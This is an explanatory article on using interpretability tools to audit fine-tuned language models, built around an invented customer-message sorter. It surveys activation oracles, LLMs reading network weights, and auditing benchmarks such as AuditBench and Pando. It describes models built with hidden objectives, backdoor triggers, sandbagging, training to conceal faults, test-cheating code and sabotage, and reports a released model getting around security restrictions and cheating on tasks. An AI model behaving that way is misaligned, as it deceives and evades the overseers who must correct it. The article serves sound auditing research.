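$$g(x) = \big(\ell^F_{\text{urgent}} - \ell^F_{\text{routine}}\big) - \big(\ell^B_{\text{urgent}} - \ell^B_{\text{routine}}\big).$$

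Someone then reads the messages with the highest values among those that staff labelled routine. In an invented example, 70 of the top 200 mention the Tilo. The Tilo appears in 4% of all messages, and staff labelled 15% of those routine. If they labelled half of all messages routine, about 1.2% of the routine ones mention the Tilo, so a random 200 of them would include two or three mentions. Nobody had to suspect the product beforehand, but the reader has to notice the name.

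### Models that describe activations

People still have to interpret lists of tokens and messages, so some researchers train a language model to help with this too. Barez and colleagues discuss LatentQA, which fine-tunes a language model to describe activations in words. Researchers have called later models of this kind activation oracles. Each training example combines an activation, a question and a known answer, such as a description of the text that produced the activation. After training, one can insert an activation from the sorter, or the difference between the sorter's activation and the base model's, and ask the trained model what it represents.

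Asking a language model to describe an activation is useful in a search because the answer can be a concept nobody had listed. But the model may produce a fluent answer even if the vector contains nothing relevant. If the question mentions customer messages, for example, the model could guess "complaints about a faulty product" without any activation at all. The investigator should therefore ask the same question about the base model's activation, a random vector of the same length, and activations from unrelated text. If the answer stays the same for all of them, it comes from the question or the describing model's biases.

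### Giving the weights to a language model

In a blog post of 2 November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that a general language model could read another network's weights without special training. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as rows of numbers, and it named the game each network had learned to play. The Oxford researcher Fazl Barez suggests in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* that Astra can probably do this only because its training included similar experiments that people had done earlier.

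*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test within days. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts. Both did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the numbers within each matrix, so they were using the weights.

They mainly used the first layer. The networks received a 10 × 10 grid with separate channels for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. If nothing ever appears in a grid cell during training, the weights from that cell keep their small starting values. The larger weights therefore form a map of the game, and a person can find the paddle's row in a simple heatmap. On three new games, Astra recovered the layout but mostly missed the rules. With a network trained on Whac-A-Mole, for example, it located all nine holes but wrongly inferred that the player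 hits a mole by stepping on it.

Language models have no such map, and the results for them were much weaker. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two 190-million-parameter models, one of which had learned to write gibberish after a trigger word. Astra could read the files but not run code. It picked the right model in 10 of 10 runs when the harmful examples had been part of training from the start, and in 7 of 10 when they came in additional training at the end. The second case is closer to fine-tuning. Random guessing would get at least 7 of 10 right about 17% of the time.

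Even the ten correct answers were based on a mistake. Astra found that some rare tokens had trained vectors in only one of the models and identified them as the trigger, but they were probably part of the gibberish.

The test most relevant to the sorter used adapters like those that LoRA trains. Two adapters gave a model harmless personas, such as explaining everything as if to a child, and two made it lie or run a scam. Astra identified the malicious adapter in 23 of 32 attempts. Guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time if the attempts were independent. But two harmless and two malicious adapters form only four different pairs, and Astra often based its answer on the layers in which harmless adapters tend to be largest. That pattern could easily be a coincidence among these four adapters. On adapters with a hidden trigger, Astra did no better than chance, with 13 of 32 right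 at one reasoning setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one. It did not identify what the malicious training had taught in any of these tests.

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, measured how often a model falls back on a likely guess. He asked Claude Opus 5.5 which language three small networks had learned to write. The networks had trained on English, Japanese in Latin letters and Python code respectively, but Claude answered "English" in all 15 attempts. It did recognise all ten untrained networks. It also told a fine-tuned model that flatters its users from an honest one in all six attempts, whereas Astra had failed in all four attempts from the weights alone in Takehi and colleagues' study. The setups differed, however, and Claude had a workspace for running calculations on the weights.

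Other studies from the same month also suggest that network size is a serious limit. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites an experiment in which Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457. On the 42 tasks in *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), the best agents could read small networks but could not yet patch language models. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes this kind of weight reading as "local arithmetic plus priors", meaning that the model calculates with a few nearby numbers and guesses the rest.

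Fine-tuned language models are far larger than these networks. Kundu needed about 36,000 tokens to print 13,586 weights in a compact format. At that rate, the 98,304 weights of a rank-4 LoRA on a single GPT-3 attention matrix would take about 260,000 tokens. For now, a language model given the sorter's weights might flag something odd about them, but it is unlikely to mention the Tilo.

### Following up a lead

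A search through 20,000 messages or a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens will always find something that looks meaningful, so the investigator has to test each lead on new messages. To test the Tilo lead, the investigator takes 100 new routine messages about other products and changes only the product's name. Suppose the sorter changes its answer to "urgent" for 34 messages when the new name is Tilo, and for 3 when it is another of the company's products. The investigator now has labeled examples for the name, and can use them to look for its direction and measure how much it contributes, as with urgency.

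Some leads reflect the subject of the training messages rather than the labels. To identify these, the company can fine-tune a second copy of the base model on the same messages with the labels shuffled. If a feature or a group of words appears in both copies, the model picked it up from reading customer messages. A link between the Tilo and urgency should appear only in the sorter trained on the real labels.

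A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the method may be too weak. The investigator can measure its sensitivity by planting a change. The company picks a second product, changes the label to urgent on some of the messages that mention it, fine-tunes another sorter on the altered data and repeats the search. If the search finds the planted product with 200 relabelled messages but misses it with 50, the original search could also have missed a real habit that the original sorter learned from 50 examples.

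## Comparing interpretability with testing the model's outputs

The company could have caught the Tilo habit from the sorter's answers alone, if somebody had thought to swap product names. Looking inside a model is worth the effort only if it reveals more than such tests do, or reveals it sooner. To find out whether it does, researchers compare the two approaches on test models in which they have planted a behaviour themselves. With an ordinary fine-tuned model, nobody would know which approach was right when the two gave different results.

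Knowing the answer isn't enough for a fair comparison. As Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, point out, an auditor with an internal tool usually also talks to the model, and talking alone may have been sufficient. Let $D$ be the questions and answers the auditor has seen, $V$ any explanation the model gave, and $W$ the output of the internal tool. For a new input $X$ to which the model answers $Y$, the tool can raise the best achievable accuracy at predicting $Y$ by at most

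$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)},$$

where $I$ is the information that $W$ gives about $Y$ beyond what $D$, $V$ and $X$ already give. If the model has stated its rule fully and truthfully, that information is zero, and even a perfect internal tool adds nothing. So auditors with and without the tool need to start from the same conversation.

### The auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with an objective that was hidden from them. The model tried to do whatever reward models score highly, even where users would dislike the result. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. One of the several techniques available to them was to look at which sparse autoencoder features were active in the model, according to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026).

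The model had learned from documents that described the behaviour, so anyone who can search such documents may find the objective stated directly. A developer auditing its own model can and should do this, but finding the objective that way is not evidence that sparse autoencoders work. The game shows that skilled people can uncover a hidden objective, but because it involved four teams and several techniques, it can't show how much any one technique contributed.

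Another game from the same year, by Taylor and colleagues, used models that deliberately did badly on tests. Players who had access only to the outputs could not identify these models. Such games are hard to repeat, because the players can't play again once they know the answer. Researchers have since replaced the players with AI agents. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

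### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. They planted each of 14 hidden behaviours in four versions. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others depend on a particular context, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

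Half of the models trained on 6,000 chat transcripts, 3,000 that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary conversations. The other half trained on 40,000 invented documents about PRISM-4 and its behaviour, much as the model in the auditing game did.

Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They extracted confessions with an automated attacker and had a language model rewrite the answers without the admissions. They then trained half of the models on the rewritten answers with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They trained the other half with KTO, which learns from good and bad examples, using the original confessions as the bad ones. The KTO models confessed less often.

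The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under study, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model in each of 13 conditions.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success |
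|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | The model continues many raw texts outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | The model writes the user's message in many conversations | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | The model continues many answers from a given opening | 51.6% |
| None | Chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | The agent writes each prompt itself | 34.5–35.0% |
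| Petri | The agent reads summaries of preset test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The model answers with and without an added honesty direction | 22.3% |

"Scaffolded" means that a second language model writes 20 or 100 different prompts, runs them all and returns the results.

The four remaining tools, which also worked on the model's activations, were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles, and steering with a direction derived from prompts that had produced confessions. Oracles and confession steering did best, and each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any kind of model. Averaged over all 56 models, the five internal tools together did about as well as chat alone, but honesty steering lowered that average a good deal. The other four averaged about 38% or 39%, roughly three points above chat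 alone.

The average also hides large differences between kinds of model. On models trained on documents and then on rewritten answers, the internal tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the equivalent models trained on transcripts, they made hardly any difference. On models trained with KTO, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points. On the KTO models trained on transcripts, which were the hardest, no tool of either kind improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

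### Why the agent did best with output-based tools

The table suggests that automating the tools mattered more than whether they used outputs or activations. Without scaffolding, the three winning tools did no better than chat. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When given prefilling, agents often forced the model to begin with words it would probably have chosen anyway. The scaffolded versions make these choices for the agent.

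The internal tools (the sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle) all ran on 50 fixed prompts that the agent could not change, whereas the scaffolded tools accept a hint from the agent and write new prompts to suit it. A model that favours Russia only in policy discussions may have nothing unusual in its activations on prompts about something else.

AuditBench also left out the comparison with the base model. Both the Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining depend on it, and Szablewski and colleagues found that the strongest results from model internals generally did too. A company that has its own base model is therefore better placed than the AuditBench agent was.

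Scaffolded text completion achieved the best score, 86.6%, on models trained on documents and then on rewritten answers, and it reached 82.6% on the KTO models trained on documents. These models had learned to produce documents about PRISM-4's behaviour, so prompting them to continue raw text probably brings back some of that content. On models trained on transcripts, the scaffolded tools gained much less. The sorter was never trained on documents about its own faults, so this kind of success would not carry over to it.

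Internal tools sometimes helped the agent find a behaviour that it usually missed with chat alone. One of the document-trained models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when specific legislation came up. With chat alone, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs. With sparse autoencoder features about regulation and criticism of government, it asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion, which don't use the model's internals. The internal evidence was therefore useful, but the agent could have identified the behaviour without it.

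None of the internal tools helped with the model that praised Anthropic's staff. Scaffolded user sampling helped in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 on another. When the model had to write the user's message, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies.

### Evidence the agent did not use

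A low score in AuditBench can mean that a tool produced no evidence or that the agent failed to use the evidence it produced. Sheshadri and colleagues call the second problem the tool-to-agent gap. To distinguish the two, they also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, a language model saw all of a tool's outputs at once and made ten guesses. In another, a judge who knew the planted behaviour decided whether each output was strong evidence for it. The judge's instructions excluded outputs too vague to help an auditor, but a judge who knows the behaviour can still recognise evidence of it much more easily than an auditor who doesn't.

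One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good lead, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Agents also misinterpreted good evidence from outputs. Petri's summaries accurately described a model's growing enthusiasm, but agents concluded that the model was flattering the user.

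A tool can also distract an agent from something it would otherwise have found. Most of Petri's preset conversations concern sabotage. Agents that read the summaries found the model that defers to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. But they found the model that cares strongly about animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone. Honesty steering was worse because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents spent their time investigating them.

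The tool-to-agent gap is a weakness of one fairly small agent with a limited budget, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may narrow it. But a better agent can't help if the tool's output contains nothing relevant.

In *Pando*, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of the small model Gemma-2-2B to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car described by ten properties, and the rule depends on between one and four of them. A third of the models also learned to explain the true rule, a third learned to explain a false one, and a third learned no explanation. An agent saw ten random examples with the model's answers, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other 90 answers.

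One of the tools measures how sensitive the answer is to each property. If $e_i$ is the vector for token $i$, and $\ell_{\text{yes}}$ and $\ell_{\text{no}}$ are the model's scores for the two answers, the sensitivity to property $f$ is

$$s_f = \sum_{i \in f} \left\lVert \frac{\partial(\ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}})}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert.$$

A refinement called relevance patching (RelP) did even better. The table shows the agents' accuracy, with a 90% margin of error of about ±2 points.

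| Agent received | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient sensitivity | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when it told the truth, but slightly hurt performance when it had learned to mislead. RelP helped in every case. To find out why the sparse autoencoder and the logit lens did not, Zhong and colleagues tested without the agent whether each tool's scores distinguished the properties in the rule from the rest. Gradient sensitivity and RelP had an AUC above 0.79. The sparse autoencoder had about 0.50, which is chance level, so no agent could have used its scores to identify the rule. The logit lens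 scores mostly reflected which property a token belonged to, whether or not the rule used that property. The model has to represent all ten properties to read the question, so a property can be decodable even if it doesn't affect the answer.

RelP's advantage might disappear if the agents could choose their own examples. They had to work from random ones, so they could not change one property at a time and see whether the sorter's answer changed, as anyone investigating it would. Even with random examples, RelP's lead over the ten-example baseline in the first column shrinks from about 10 points with three examples to about 5 with ten, and it narrows further with more.

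### How far test models resemble ordinary ones

All of these results depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Narrow training can leave unusually clear traces in the activations, which makes internal tools look more effective than they would otherwise. To measure how much the training method matters, Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models, with about a billion parameters each, to have one of three harmless habits, such as favouring Italian dishes whenever food came up. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. If the habit was easier to read from one model's activations than from another's, this was therefore not simply because the first model showed it more often.

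The methods still gave very different results. In the most realistic one, the researchers altered part of the data from the model's original preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and then repeated that training. The resulting models were usually among the hardest to read. Models that learned a habit only by imitating another model's answers were also hard to read. Activation oracles identified the habit 16.3% of the time in these imitators, compared with 41.1% in the models trained directly. The rate was 10.8% in the models with the realistic training and 5.6% in imitators of models that had learned the habit from preference pairs.

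Adding unrelated data, which Minder and colleagues had found to hide the traces, had no consistent effect here. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the habit clearly harder to find in two and easier in two, and made little difference in four. The rankings of the training methods also differed between habits and between the two base models. The habits are trivial and the models are tiny, so the percentages themselves don't matter much. But a tool's score on test models made in a single way is a poor guide to how it will do on other models.

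Narrow training can also damage a test model, which can make it harder to investigate. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the *Pando* models that had learned no explanation. Their scores for general conversation had fallen to 85.7% of the base model's, which made them poor models for testing how well questioning works. A language model could also easily tell their reasoning from the base model's. Retraining the 80 models with preference pairs removed most of the damage. The logit lens improved most on the models that had recovered most, so its failure in *Pando* may be partly due to the damage.

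AuditBench trained models not to confess, which was meant to make the benchmark more realistic. On document-trained models, internal tools scored 6.7 points higher than chat when this training used rewritten answers, but 3.5 points lower when it used KTO. The KTO result is surprising because one would expect training against confession to hinder questioning and leave the internal evidence intact. KTO may change the activations that these tools read, or the agents may no longer have been able to confirm a good lead by asking about it. AuditBench doesn't distinguish these explanations, but the result is evidence against the hope that internal tools will work best on models that have learned to hide something.

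Wang and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to take demographic shortcuts on medical questions, such as choosing a lower dose for Asian patients. They trained only on the final answer, so the training didn't dictate the reasoning the models wrote when asked to think step by step. An agent then audited 163 of these models. It did better on models whose reasoning mentioned the bias more often, with a rank correlation of 0.79. All three internal tools helped with the racial bias, but honesty steering made the audit worse for the age bias.

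Wang and colleagues conclude that a test model's general quality predicts how much the tools reveal about it, but the direction of the relationship varies. The tools revealed more about models with the racial bias when those models had kept more of their medical knowledge, and less about models with the gender bias when those had kept more of their conversational ability. This makes it hard to correct a benchmark score for the quality of its models. The results do suggest an easy test for the sorter. The company can ask it to reason before it answers and check whether "Tilo" appears among the reasons, though the sorter may still be using the name even if it never appears.

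### What developers have done with their own models

Released models avoid the problem of artificial training, but nobody has a list of right answers to check findings against. Anthropic has published the most about this. For the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, it compared the model at different points in training to track the development of signs that the model recognised tests. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into sentences and found cases in which the model apparently believed it was in a test but didn't say so. It supported these findings with independent methods.

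*White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes a program that picked out training transcripts in which certain internal features were unusually active. Some showed the model getting around security restrictions. In one, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. People could confirm what the model did by reading the transcript, but the feature's label is harder to confirm, because the feature was active on words like "dishonest" and might respond to the vocabulary of wrongdoing rather than to anything like guilt.

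Explaining a change made by post-training is harder than finding a suspicious transcript. According to *Split Personality*, a personal research page that discusses the same system card, Mythos Preview cheated on tasks and was overeager more often after post-training, while deception hardly changed. Anthropic reportedly struggled to attribute these changes to internal mechanisms. Both accounts are second-hand, so they are weak evidence about the details. OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment in GPT-4o is still the clearest explanation of a behaviour change in a large commercial model. Steering confirmed the role of the features in that case, but OpenAI had caused the change on purpose.

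Developers also test their audits as a whole. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated agent examine five models. Together they identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs were not trained to conceal their aims, so the result is reassuring about open sabotage but provides little evidence about whether internal tools would catch a model that hides its aims.

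### Leads to check, or evidence in its own right

One can regard interpretability as a source of ideas, which researchers then confirm by testing the model's behaviour. Most of the successes so far have worked this way. The agent used the feature for regulation to choose what to ask about, and the model's answers confirmed the idea. On this view, imprecise labels and meaningless features do little harm, provided that checking a lead takes less work than finding one. The case for using interpretability this way is strongest when a behaviour depends on a rare trigger, because there are far too many possible inputs to try them all, and a single word from an internal tool can reduce the search to a few hundred.

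Others think internal evidence should count even where behaviour can't confirm it. Suppose a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. Further tests will show more good behaviour but won't reveal what the model does at other times. If suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested makes its behaviour worse, and comparable random changes to its activations do not, the auditor has evidence that no ordinary test could have provided. Barez and colleagues similarly argue for studying internal mechanisms because behavioural safety measures are not robust to deception. They add that it isn't clear whether current internal methods are good enough to make up for this weakness.

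Internal evidence needs to be most reliable in the cases where it is hardest to check. Researchers can measure how often a tool is right on test models, but Szablewski and colleagues show that the score depends heavily on how the test models were made. An intervention is better evidence than a feature's label because it changes the model's behaviour in a way that anyone can observe. However, suppressing a representation may damage the model in ways that can be mistaken for honesty about its aims.

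There is no reason to expect the sorter to hide anything, and the company can test it on any message. Swapping the product's name in a message and comparing the labels gives better evidence about the effect of the Tilo's name than any feature inside the model. Internal evidence is more useful for shortcuts that nobody has yet managed to separate from urgency in a test message.
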